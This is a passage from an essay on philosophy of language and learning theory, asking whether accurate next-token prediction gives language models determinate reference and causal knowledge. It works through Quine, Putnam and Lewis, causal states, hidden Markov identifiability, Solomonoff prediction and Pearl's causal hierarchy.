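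Green prefers a simpler argument. When he utters the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" with some sense of its grammar but no idea that it means a dog is barking, "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Language models are also sensitive to grammar, so their words keep their usual meanings. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, likewise argues that a model's outputs can be meaningful because they depend on an existing language, even if the model has no meaningful mental states.

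In a 2025 reply, *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argues that history alone can't determine reference in the way Mandelkern and Linzen need. History can explain why our word "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, since there was no XYZ here, but not why it refers to H2O and not to oxygen, since every encounter with water was also an encounter with oxygen. Appealing to chemists doesn't help much. They too use the word for impure samples, and how pure the water must be depends on whether they want a warm bath for a reaction or are studying isotopes. Ostertag grants that a model's words would refer if the model had the right intentions, or if reference didn't require deferring to other speakers, but he doubts that either is the case.

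A causal history that involves water also involves oxygen, just as one that involves rabbits also involves their ears, so history doesn't rule out "rabbit part". It does seem to rule out proxy functions, because the causal chain behind the name "Ana" leads to Ana and not to Ben. Grammatical evidence, such as Evans's example of the white foot, counts against "rabbit part" but not against proxy functions. A defender who uses both history and grammar can therefore exclude far more readings than with either alone.

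Appealing to the history of a language model's words mostly moves the question from its words to ours. If the model's "rabbit" inherits its reference from ours, it is exactly as determinate as ours, and Quine's original question was whether ours is determinate. Green accepts this, since he asks only that models' words be no more indeterminate than everyday speech. He also accepts that "Aristotle" in a model's output may sometimes not refer determinately to either the philosopher or the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis.

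Externalism may answer the doubt about what a model's words refer to, but it doesn't support Sutskever's claim that accurate prediction brings understanding. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. If reference requires so little knowledge, a model that predicts badly can refer too, and greater accuracy adds nothing to its ability to refer. Søgaard makes this objection using the example of a model that has learned only that capital letters often follow periods. That model has the same causal connection to its training text as a better one.

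### Charity and natural properties

Davidson's principle of charity might narrow the choice of readings, but it cannot rule out those produced by proxy functions. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) quotes his summary that we make most sense of other people when we interpret them "in a way that optimizes agreement." If a model produces thousands of sentences that are true when "rabbit" means rabbits and mostly false when it means carrots, then by this principle we should choose rabbits. But proxy functions preserve the truth value of every sentence, so we agree with the model exactly as much on the shifted reading as on the usual one.

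Charity is also riskier with machines than with people, because we share needs and senses with other people and so have a reason to expect similar beliefs. An interpreter who charitably assumed that the wolf classifier was responding to the wolves would have misjudged how it would label a snowy photograph with no wolf in it.

David Lewis proposed a broader form of interpretation that uses all the physical facts about a person to work out what they believe and want. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) applies the idea to AI. Researchers can know nearly every computational fact about a neural network, whereas nobody knows all the physical facts about a human brain. Chalmers says that most theories of mental content appeal to what a state carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. Theories based on information work well for perception,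 as with a state that becomes active whenever there is a cat. Theories based on use work better for abstract concepts such as democracy, though he notes that they "often leave many indeterminacies." A text-only model has no perception, so an interpreter has to rely on use or on information that reaches the model indirectly, through what people write.

Lewis also suggested a way to choose among readings that fit the use of words equally well. He called properties more natural if they mark real similarities between things. Being a cat is a fairly natural property, whereas being either a cat or a cherry is not. On his view, other things being equal, a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits how people use it. Philosophers call this reference magnetism.

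Lewis was responding in part to Putnam, whose argument goes beyond Quine's. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam reinterpreted the sentence "A cat is on a mat" using the invented predicates "cat*" and "mat*," which apply to different things in different situations.

| Situation | "Cat*" is true of | "Mat*" is true of | Is a cat on a mat? | Is a cat* on a mat*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | Yes | Yes |
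| A cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | Yes | Yes |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | No | No |

Under the reinterpretation, "cat" refers to cherries in the actual world, yet the reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the same possible situations as the original. Putnam showed how to extend the method to a whole language. This matters for the prediction argument because it relies heavily on "what if" questions. Even if a model correctly described what would happen in every imaginable situation, its answers alone would not show that its word "cat" refers to cats rather than cherries.

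Putnam also anticipated attempts to add a condition on reference, such as that a word must refer to whatever causes people to use it. He said this was just more theory. The condition is itself a sentence, and one can reinterpret "cause" and "refer" so that it comes out true on the shifted reading. Lewis answered that words must actually refer to natural candidates, whether or not anyone accepts a sentence saying so. His reply shows that Putnam's reinterpretation can't rule out such a constraint, though it doesn't prove that one exists.

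### Could a preference for short descriptions do the same work?

Sutskever's argument from compression suggests a substitute for Lewis's natural properties. If learning favors short descriptions, it might favor cats over cats*, because the definition of "cat*" takes up most of a table.

A preference for brevity can't decide between "cat" and "cat*", because compression selects among networks and these are two readings of one network. The network has the same weights on both readings and takes the same number of bits to store. Brevity can help when rival hypotheses predict different text, or when they are different programs that predict the same text.

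Brevity can help us choose between interpretations only if we measure the length of the interpretation itself, meaning the rule that links the network's internal states to things in the world. In English, the rule that links a state to cats is shorter than the rule that links it to cats*. But in a language with short words for the starred properties, the rule for cats* would be shorter, because "cat" would need a long definition. Brevity therefore favors cats only if the short words in the language we write the rule in already stand for natural properties. So a preference for short descriptions relies on something like Lewis's naturalness and can't replace it.

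Putnam's argument threatens this proposal. Anyone who says that the network's states represent whatever gives the shortest interpretation has to state that interpretation in some language, and the words of that language can be reinterpreted too. Lewis can stop the regress by saying that some properties are objectively more natural than others. A defender of compression has to make the same claim to stop it, and the training procedure provides no evidence for that claim. Søgaard reports a related doubt from the philosopher Frances Egan, who thinks simplicity is a matter of our convenience and finds it hard to see how convenience could determine what a system's states are about.

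### Are a model's outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had suitable intentions, and that language models can't have these. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Whether she has said something about an animal or about sports equipment depends on which she had in mind. If she meant the animal and the object turns out to be a baseball bat, what she said was false, even if everyone around her took her to mean the baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that, without such an intention, there is no fact about what "bat" means in a model's output.

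They don't require a conscious decision behind every word. It is enough that Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat, and that one of them leads her to speak. They give several reasons why a model has nothing comparable:

- A tokenizer cuts text into frequent strings of characters, which often don't match units of meaning.
- The model gives "bat" the same vector in both senses.
- A network of the same design can process proteins or brain scans, and has no way of telling which kind of data it has received.
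- Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so any beliefs the model has are about tokens.

The point about vectors is true only of the first step. A transformer starts with one vector for the token "bat" but then adjusts it to fit the surrounding text. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on BERT in which the adjusted vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate groups for its different senses. Inferring the content of the model's beliefs from its training task is the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner identified. The other two reasons show that meaning is not built into the network at the start, just as a newborn's auditory nerve doesn't divide speech into units of meaning, but they leave open what the network learns.

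A deeper problem is that their contrast between Sita and the model assumes that Sita's concepts have definite meanings. Quine would ask what makes her concept refer to bats and not to undetached parts of bats. If her history and her use of the concept settle this, a model might have some of that too. If nothing settles it, Sita's words are no more determinate than the model's. English* raises the same question. If a proxy function defines English*, a child who grew up among its speakers would hear the same sentences in the same circumstances as an English-speaking child, and could end up with an identical brain.

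Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, their conclusion weakens the prediction argument less than it appears to. They accept that people learn true things from language models. If a user asks which mammals can fly and the model answers that bats can, the user takes "bat" to mean the animal, because only that reading makes the answer relevant and informative. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning," which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker produced the words. But ersatz meaning doesn't explain why the answers are so often true on that reading. A good internal model of the subject would explain it, and a language model could have one even if its words have no literal meaning.

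### Søgaard's classification

Søgaard finds five positions in the literature on this debate and sorts them by whether they grant models two kinds of meaning, inferential and referential. Inferential meaning is how words relate to other words, as when "car" implies "vehicle." Referential meaning is how words relate to things.

| Position | Inferential meaning? | Referential meaning? | Examples of defenders |
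|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| Inference only | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Reference through structure | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure resembles that of the world | Søgaard's earlier work |
| Reference through history | Yes | Yes, because the words come from a community that uses them to refer | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch |
| Reference for chatbots only | Yes | Only after learning from human feedback | Butlin; Mollo and Millière |

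He thinks the dispute between the first two positions is partly about the word "syntax." Models are too small to memorize most of their training text, so they have to guess, and he argues that guessing well requires knowing how words relate in meaning. This argument is close to Sutskever's argument from compression, and it supports inferential meaning much better than it supports reference.

Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a base model so good at conversation that further training changes none of its weights. The resulting chatbot would be identical to the base model, yet on this view only the chatbot could refer, which he finds absurd. An externalist need not agree, because people on Earth and Twin Earth can also be alike internally in every relevant way and still refer to different liquids. His objection that causal history makes reference too easy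 to achieve is stronger. He describes two models trained on the same sentence about Benny slamming a door. One learns to associate doors with slamming, and the other learns to associate doors with Benny. Their causal histories give no reason to say that the first understands better, although it plainly does.

Søgaard's own view is a sixth, on which both structure and history contribute. Color words might get their reference mainly from structure, because the relations between colors form a distinctive pattern, while proper names might get theirs mainly from history. Combining the two is attractive for the same reason as combining history with grammar, because each excludes readings that the other allows. But Søgaard claims evidence only for what he calls weak reference, which connects a model's representations to other representations, such as those of a vision system or a human brain. Quine's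 question was about what Søgaard calls strong reference, which would connect a model's representations to the world itself.

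## Does optimal prediction single out one model of the source?

The strictest version of Sutskever's claim concerns a perfect predictor, one with zero divergence in every context. Whether such a predictor must contain a model of the generating process is partly a mathematical question, and existing theorems answer much of it. They support Sutskever's claim about what a small predictor must track, but they also show that very different sources can produce the same text.

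### Lookup tables

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers have stored a sensible reply for every conversation possible within some fixed time. Block thought the machine could pass for a person without being intelligent, and concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behavior. A table of the correct next-token probabilities for every context would work the same way as Block's machine.

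With a vocabulary of 50,000, a table with one row for every 20-token context needs 50,000²⁰ rows, or about 10⁹⁴. Most of these contexts are gibberish and could be left out. If English carries about one bit of information per character, a 20-token passage of about 96 characters carries 96 bits, which leaves roughly 2⁹⁶ plausible passages, or 10²⁹. A training set of ten trillion tokens contains at most one in 10¹⁶ of them. A network that also predicts well after passages missing from its training set can't be doing so by looking up stored rows.

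The table is therefore a counterexample to the claim that perfect prediction always requires a model, unless the table itself counts as a model. Sutskever's argument requires a limit on the predictor's size, which is why he puts it in terms of compression. A predictor much smaller than the table has to treat many contexts alike. What it must contain depends on which contexts it can treat alike without predicting worse.

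### Causal states

The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young answered that question in 1989 with the idea of a causal state. Two past sequences belong to the same causal state if every possible future, of any length, has the same probability after one as after the other. A predictor can treat two such sequences as the same without losing accuracy. If it does this with sequences from different causal states, it will sometimes give the wrong probabilities.

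Suppose a source writes 0s and 1s. It never writes two 0s in a row, and after a 1 it is equally likely to write either symbol. A prediction table with one row for each permitted sequence of 20 symbols would have 17,711 rows. But the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last one, so the process has two causal states, one for sequences ending in 0 and one for sequences ending in 1.

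In the long run, two-thirds of the symbols are 1s. A predictor that tracks the causal state has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, on the symbol after each 1 and no loss on the symbol after each 0, for an average of 0.462 nats per symbol. A predictor that merges the two states does best by always giving 1 a probability of 2/3, and its average loss is 0.637. Merging the states therefore increases the loss by 0.174 nats per symbol.

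In this example, a two-row table of the last symbol would predict just as well as tracking states. That isn't true of another standard example, a source that produces 1s only in runs of even length. After a 0 or a completed pair of 1s, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. This process also has two causal states, depending on whether the current run of 1s is odd or even in length. A table of the last 20 symbols fails whenever all 20 are 1s, because it can't show where the run began. A machine that switches between two states at every 1 never fails after the first 0, so this small model of the process predicts better than any table of recent symbols, however long.

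Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that, in general, no summary of the past predicts better than the causal states. They also proved that any other summary that predicts equally well only divides the causal states more finely, apart from differences that have probability zero. The causal states are therefore the unique simplest summary that loses no predictive power. The proof uses the fact that a mixture of different distributions is more uncertain than those distributions are on average, which is why merging the two states in the first example raised the loss.

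This is the best mathematical support for premise 4 of the prediction argument, that no system of feasible size can predict nearly perfectly without internal states that track the generating process. A perfect predictor of any design must respond to every difference in the past text that affects the future text. If the murderer's identity affects what comes later in a novel, the predictor must distinguish clues that point to one suspect from clues that point to another.

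But the theorems assume that the source's statistics stay the same over time, whereas language changes and documents have beginnings and ends. They also concern a summary of the past that must be sufficient for predicting the whole future, not only the next word. Suppose one story mentions a letter from the hero's mother and another mentions a letter from his father. The next word may have the same probabilities in both, although "she" will be more likely than "he" a few sentences later in the story about the mother. A predictor that discards the text as it reads has to store which parent sent the letter. A transformer can look back at the word "mother" later, so the theorems don't show that its internal activity at any one moment contains the whole causal state.

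The name "causal state" is also misleading. Shalizi and Crutchfield say that causality enters their theory "only in an extremely weak sense," in which one kind of event regularly follows another. By that standard, a falling barometer can help define the causal state of the weather. This leaves open whether a predictor can also work out what happens when someone moves the needle.

### Different sources of the same text

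Suppose one person repeatedly tosses a fair coin and records the results, while another alternates between two fair coins. The two records have the same probability distribution, so no statistical test could tell them apart. Both processes have only one causal state, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. A perfect predictor of the second record therefore doesn't need an internal state that tracks which coin is in use.

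The second source is a simple hidden Markov model. In such a model, a hidden state changes at random or by a fixed rule, and at each step the model emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on the hidden state. An observer sees only the symbols. To find the probability of a sequence, one starts with a row of probabilities for the hidden states, π, and multiplies it by one matrix T for each symbol:

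P(x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ) = π T(x₁) T(x₂) ... T(xₙ) **1**

where **1** is a column of ones, which adds up the results. With two coins in alternation, π is (½, ½). Multiplying it by the matrix for either heads or tails gives (¼, ¼), which is half of π. Every sequence of n tosses thus has probability (½)ⁿ, and the observer never learns anything about which coin comes next.

The formula also shows how less trivial cases arise. If we insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between neighboring factors, they cancel out, so the probabilities of all sequences stay the same. We can then absorb the inserted matrices into the T's and read the result as a different machine, as long as it contains no negative probabilities. This machine can have the same number of hidden states as the original but move between them differently.

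Gilbert (1959), in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, calculated how many parameters this leaves undetermined when each hidden state always produces the same symbol. In the standard case, the number is Σ n(y)² − N for a chain with N states, of which n(y) produce the symbol y. For example, if a chain has four hidden states, two that produce a 0 and two that produce a 1, twelve independent numbers describe how it moves between states. Even an infinite record of its output leaves four of them undetermined.

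In *Identifiability of hidden Markov information sources and their minimum degrees of freedom*, Ito, Amari and Kobayashi (1992) used linear algebra to completely solve the open problem of deciding when two such chains generate the same process. Researchers can therefore tell exactly which sources of this kind a perfect predictor could not distinguish.

Some hidden sources are identifiable. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (Tune, Nguyen and Roughan, 2013) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering a hidden Markov model's parameters, using known results about decomposing tensors (tables with more than two dimensions). But the parameters are recovered only within a class of models that the researcher has chosen, so someone who assumes that only one coin is in use will never find the other. Recovery also doesn't determine which hidden state is number 1 and which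 is number 2, since swapping the labels throughout leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

This is underdetermination rather than indeterminacy in Quine's sense, because there is a fact about how many coins are in the room, and anyone who opens the door can discover it. Underdetermination still limits the claim about perfect prediction. A perfect predictor must reflect whatever differences in the source affect the text, but it need not reflect the rest of the source, even if the rest would matter a great deal in other circumstances. If someone secretly swapped one of the two coins for a weighted one, the odds on every second toss would change, and a predictor with no state for the coins would have no basis for expecting this.

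### Predictors that need more states than the source

One might still expect the best predictor to be a copy of the source, perhaps with the irrelevant parts removed. In fact it can need infinitely many states when the source has two. Consider a source with hidden states A and B:

- In A, it always writes a 1. Half the time it then stays in A, and half the time it moves to B.
- In B, it writes a 1 and stays in B half the time. The other half of the time, it writes a 0 and returns to A.

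After a 0, an observer knows the source is in A. After a 1, the observer can't tell whether the source has moved and therefore needs a belief state, meaning the probabilities of A and B given everything seen so far. Bayes's rule gives a new belief state after each additional 1.

| Number of 1s since the last 0 | Probability that the source is in B | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|
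| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| n | n/(n + 1) | n/(2n + 2) |

The last column never repeats, so every length of run is a separate causal state, and a perfect predictor has to count runs of any length. A machine is unifilar if its current state and the symbol it emits always determine its next state. This source isn't unifilar, because a 1 emitted in A can lead to either A or B. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, explain that non-unifilar sources generally require infinitely many predictive states, often uncountably many. The belief states of one of their two-state machines form a Cantor set, the fractal left after repeatedly removing the middle of every interval.

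The smallest generator of a sequence can be hard to find even when the predictor is simple. In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) studied sequences of two symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. They found that the smallest generator takes three different forms, depending on the probabilities, and that a generator proposed earlier for some of these sequences was not the smallest. The difference between the memory needed for prediction and for generation was largest when the sequences were almost completely random.

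These results both support and weaken Sutskever's argument. A predictor that keeps correct beliefs about A and B does seem to model the source, and it is compact because one short updating rule yields every row of the table. Researchers have tested whether transformers learn such beliefs. But a device that counts 1s and looks up n/(2n + 2) predicts just as well and represents neither state. A source that counted its 1s and chose its next symbol accordingly would also produce exactly the same text, so the text doesn't show whether the source has two hidden states or infinitely many.

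An imperfect predictor can also do almost as well with far fewer states. Suppose it counts up to nine and then gives a 0 a probability of ½ for all longer runs. Runs that long account for only about 0.6 percent of positions, and the predictor's error there is small, so its average loss rises by less than 0.00003 nats per symbol. Perfect prediction requires infinitely many states here, but eleven are enough to make the divergence almost unmeasurable. We can therefore infer very little about the internal states of a merely excellent predictor from a theorem about optimal ones.

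### Solomonoff's theorem

If many sources fit the same text, a predictor might choose among them by favoring short descriptions. The purest form of this compression argument is an ideal predictor that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It combines every hypothesis a computer program can express, giving each a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the hypothesis's shortest program. Shorter hypotheses therefore start with more weight. As text arrives, hypotheses that predicted it well gain weight and the others lose it.

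Call the true source μ and the Solomonoff predictor M. Because μ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, M always gives a text x at least μ's share of the probability, as *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* sets out:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about log loss:

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + K(μ) ln 2

The left side is M's total loss on the text. The right side is the total loss of someone who knew the true probabilities from the start, plus a constant of K(μ) ln 2 nats, which stays the same however long the text is. If the shortest program for the source had a billion bits, M would lose at most 693 million extra nats, or about 0.00007 nats per token over ten trillion tokens. When the source isn't random, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) limits the number of wrong guesses to about 1.4 times the length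 in bits of a program that generates the sequence.

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) describes the central result, that M's predictions rapidly converge to the true probabilities. The only condition on the source is that some program can compute those probabilities. M doesn't need to start with any knowledge of language or physics.

However, the guarantee covers only predictions, not the hypotheses behind them. If two programs give every text the same probability, each new token changes their weights by the same factor, so the ratio between the weights never changes. In the room with two coins, M gives more weight to the program with one coin because it is shorter, even though it is the wrong model of the source, and no amount of text will correct this.

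The bound also leaves room for errors in rare but important cases. Failing to work out the culprit's name in a detective novel adds about 2.2 nats to the loss, so a bound of 693 million nats would allow this failure in some 300 million novels. The theorem also applies only to text that the source actually produces. If a user types something that no writer in the training data would ever have written, the theorem gives no useful guarantee about the model's predictions.

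No program can compute M, so no real system is a Solomonoff predictor. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length. Defenders reply to the first problem that computable approximations exist, and to the second that predictors based on different languages eventually agree. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that one can't rely on both replies, because the computable approximations don't always come to agree. This matters for the compression argument because a trained network is at best a computable approximation, so its results may keep reflecting its design even after a great deal of data.

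### Do equally good predictors represent text in the same way?

Even if text leaves the source open, it might still determine what a good predictor looks like inside. For the last layer of a language model, there is a surprisingly simple theorem. A model turns a context x into a vector f(x), has a vector g(y) for each token y, and computes

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Pick any token y₀ for comparison. The formula then implies

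f(x) · [g(y) − g(y₀)] = ln p(y | x) − ln p(y₀ | x)

Suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′ of the same length, gives exactly the same probabilities. The right side is then the same for both models. If f(x) has 1,000 components, we need 1,000 such equations to solve for it, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is large enough to provide them if the token vectors point in enough different directions. Solving them gives f(x) = A f′(x), where A is the same matrix for every context, as Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021. Two perfect predictors of this kind therefore have the same last layer, up to a change of coordinates.

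In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem to models whose vectors have different lengths or don't point in enough directions. They used it to explain some regularities that researchers keep finding in language models. In many models, for example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest." They proved that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same next-token probabilities have such a property or none do. Under those conditions, if one perfect predictor has the property, so do all the others, and it isn't an accident of that model's training.

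This supports Sutskever less than it may appear to, because the last layer is only one step from the output. The theorem mostly shows that equal outputs require equal inputs to that step. A lookup table that stored the vector f(x) for every context would satisfy the theorem as well as any network, so we can't use it to distinguish Block's machine from a system that works out its answers.

It also requires the probabilities to be exactly equal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) showed that near equality isn't enough. The researchers built pairs of models that have the same most likely token but arrange the other tokens around it differently. Then they lengthened the token vectors, which concentrates almost all of the probability on the most likely token. The divergence between the two models fell from 0.89 to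 0.0001. On a measure of how closely a linear transformation relates their internal vectors, where 1 is a perfect match, the models never scored above 0.001. They still differed in which of the unlikely tokens they gave slightly more probability, which hardly affects log loss but determines how the vectors are arranged.

The constructed pairs are extreme, and Nielsen and colleagues looked for something similar in trained networks. They trained image classifiers with only two numbers in the last layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other between cars and horses. The measure of similarity between them was 0.55. The two networks were not close in divergence, though, so they show that equally good models can differ internally, but not that this happens when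 models make nearly identical predictions. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, which gives some reason to expect more agreement among large models.

A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that models are guaranteed to have similar last layers if they agree on their logits, the scores that the formula above converts into probabilities. This condition is stricter than a small divergence because it counts unlikely tokens as much as likely ones. A small divergence does limit the difference in logits if no token's probability falls below some minimum τ, but the squared difference can still be as large as 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a minimum of one in a billion and a divergence of 0.01 nats, this limit would allow a typical logit among 50,000 to be off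 by nearly 600, far more than logits normally vary.

In the 2026 experiments, Nielsen and colleagues trained "teacher" networks to recognize 33 kinds of birds in pictures, along with attributes such as the color of the crest. They then trained "student" networks to copy the teachers' predictions of the kind of bird. Students trained to minimize the divergence named the birds at least as well as their teachers, but a linear classifier could recover the attributes from their last layer only slightly more often than by chance. Students trained to match the logits kept much more of this information in recoverable form. The networks classified images and had small last layers, so the numbers may not carry over to language models. But the usual training of a language model also minimizes a divergence, so its objective alone doesn't guarantee that two good predictors represent a concept in the same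 way.

Actual language models do seem to grow more alike as they improve. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measures how strongly each earlier token influences a model's output. It proves that, under mild assumptions, sufficiently smooth models with similar logits have similar patterns of influence. Its experiments compare 26 pairs of openly released models on 100 documents. Agreement between different families of models was near zero early in training, until the model beat a baseline that predicts each token from only the previous one, and then rose as the loss fell. This is evidence for part of premise 5, since ordinary training seems to lead different networks to rely on the same parts of the text.

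Even if networks all learn the same representation, it may not match the source. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if every successful training run produces it, up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden quantities that produced the data. A thousand networks trained on the record of the two coins could all converge on the same representation without any of them representing the coins.

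The earlier theorems covered only the last layer. Nelson and colleagues prove that the layers before it are also nearly identifiable in the statistical sense, as long as the later layers don't stretch or squeeze distances too much. To connect these layers to the hidden quantities, they have to assume that the source turns those quantities into data without much distortion. They prove this connection for networks that encode an input and reconstruct it perfectly, not for next-token predictors.

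## Can cause and effect be learned from text?

According to premise 6 of the prediction argument, a good predictor's internal states amount to a causal model, which could be used to work out what happens when a child pushes the barometer's needle down. But the record of the two coins showed that a predictor can match a text perfectly and still miss part of its source. For causes, a theorem establishes how much cannot be determined from observation alone.

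### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Questions of association are about what we can infer from one observation about another, such as what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if someone did something, such as whether taking an aspirin would cure a headache. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

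Suppose a machine has two lamps, X and Y, each either on (1) or off (0). An observer who can't touch the machine records the state of both lamps every minute. Both are on 40 percent of the time, and both are off 40 percent of the time. X alone is on 10 percent of the time, and so is Y alone. The lamps are therefore in the same state with probability 0.8, and P(Y=1 | X=1) is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

Several machines would produce this record. Y may have a sensor that copies X and makes a mistake one time in five, or X may copy Y in the same way. It may also be that a hidden timer drives both lamps and neither affects the other. An engineer could test whether Y copies X by forcing X on by hand, which is the intervention do(X=1). If Y copies X, Y will then be on with probability 0.8. If X copies Y, Y will still be on half the time.

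| | Y copies X | X copies Y | A timer drives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(Y=1 given X=1), by watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P(Y=1 given do(X=0)) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P(X=1 given do(Y=1)) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A predictor that reads the record has the same minimum loss for all three machines, about 1.19 nats per pair of lamps. It can reach that minimum without any information about which machine produced the record, and a longer record won't help identify the machine.

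Experiments can also fail to settle what would have happened in a particular case if the cause had been different. Suppose they show that lamp Y copies lamp X imperfectly, so that Y is on with probability 0.8 when the engineer forces X on and 0.2 when she forces X off. Two different faults could produce these results. One reverses Y's signal 20 percent of the time. The other leaves Y stuck on 20 percent of the time and stuck off another 20 percent, and Y copies X faithfully the remaining 60 percent. Now suppose both lamps are on, and she asks whether Y would have been on if X had been off. With the reversing fault, the answer is certainly no. With the sticking fault, there is a 25 percent chance (0.2/0.8) that Y was stuck on and would have stayed on.

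### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that such cases are typical. According to their causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every causal system, facts about association don't determine all the facts about intervention, and facts about intervention don't determine all the counterfactuals. "Almost every" means that a system picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being an exception. Between association and intervention there are no exceptions, so every system has a rival that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. When the variables are correlated, one such rival has a single hidden cause that drives all of them, like the timer.

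The gap can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. In a hypothetical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74 percent of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32 percent of those who don't. But if everyone were given the drug, only 25 percent would survive, while 40 percent would survive if nobody took it. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease, and the drug helps only them. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant people in this population have, so the observed survival rates reflect the doctors' good choice of patients as well as the drug's effect.

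The theorem rules out a simple version of Sutskever's argument, in which a system that compresses observations well enough must discover what causes what. More data or computing power doesn't help. The theorem doesn't rule out causal inference from observations combined with assumptions. For example, if rain and sprinkler use are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with wet grass, then the wet grass probably isn't causing both, since a common cause would normally make them correlated. Bareinboim and colleagues note that researchers can often recover fragments of the causal structure in this way. The lamp example offers no such clue because it has only two variables.

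### Which words make a difference

Pietsch's claim that language models learn causal structure by comparing contexts is based on a similarity between training and the experimental method. In the method of difference, an experimenter compares two cases that differ in one circumstance and checks whether the outcome differs. For example, someone in an unfamiliar room can learn which switch controls which light by flipping one switch at a time. For a language model, the circumstances are the tokens so far and the outcome is the next token. After "the English word 'dog' translates to the German," the next word is "Hund." Changing "German" to "French" changes the next word to "chien," while changing "word" to "token" makes no difference. A network has a higher loss if it fails to learn either of these facts.

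Pietsch's weather example is closer to a causal claim. Rain makes the street wet, and people's raincoats coincide with wet streets in 95 percent of cases. He argues that a network trained to predict wet streets will learn to ignore the raincoats, because relying on them even slightly would cause errors that relying on rain alone would not.

This is a good account of how training finds the words that help predict the next word, but a word can do that without standing for a cause. "The street was wet" makes it more likely that the next sentence will mention rain, although wet streets don't cause rain. In the lamp record, changing the entry for X from 0 to 1 changes the correct prediction for Y, whichever machine produced the record. The argument about raincoats also works only when the text mentions the rain. If the text mentions only raincoats, the best predictor uses them.

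The person in the unfamiliar room learns about the wiring by flipping the switches. If she could only watch, and the residents always flipped two switches together, she couldn't tell which one controlled the light. Pietsch acknowledges that the method requires all other relevant factors to stay the same. He assumes that in text, every other factor either shows up in the tokens or makes no difference, and he grants that this assumption can fail, as it does for the hidden timer. He also accepts that when words always occur together, the data can't show which one makes the difference.

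### Text that reports experiments

Text has an advantage over the lamp record because people write about what they did. Suppose the record also contains notes by the engineer, such as "I switched X on by hand, and Y was off." A predictor must now estimate the probability of "off" at the end of each note. If X copies Y, the right probability is 0.5. A predictor that assumes the opposite wiring gives "off" a probability of only 0.2, which raises its log loss by an average of 0.22 nats per note. With the notes, a predictor therefore achieves a lower log loss if it knows which lamp copies which. After twenty notes, even odds between the two wirings would typically become about 87 to 1 in favor of the correct one.

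This is consistent with the theorem because the notes record the results of interventions on the lamps, even though reading them is only observation. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) make the same point about scientific papers, where experimental data remain interventional for someone who only reads the paper. Pearl argued that a system that only optimizes some property of its data stays at the level of association if it makes "no reference to the world outside the data." Lampinen, Chan and colleagues suggest that explanations in the text could supply that reference.

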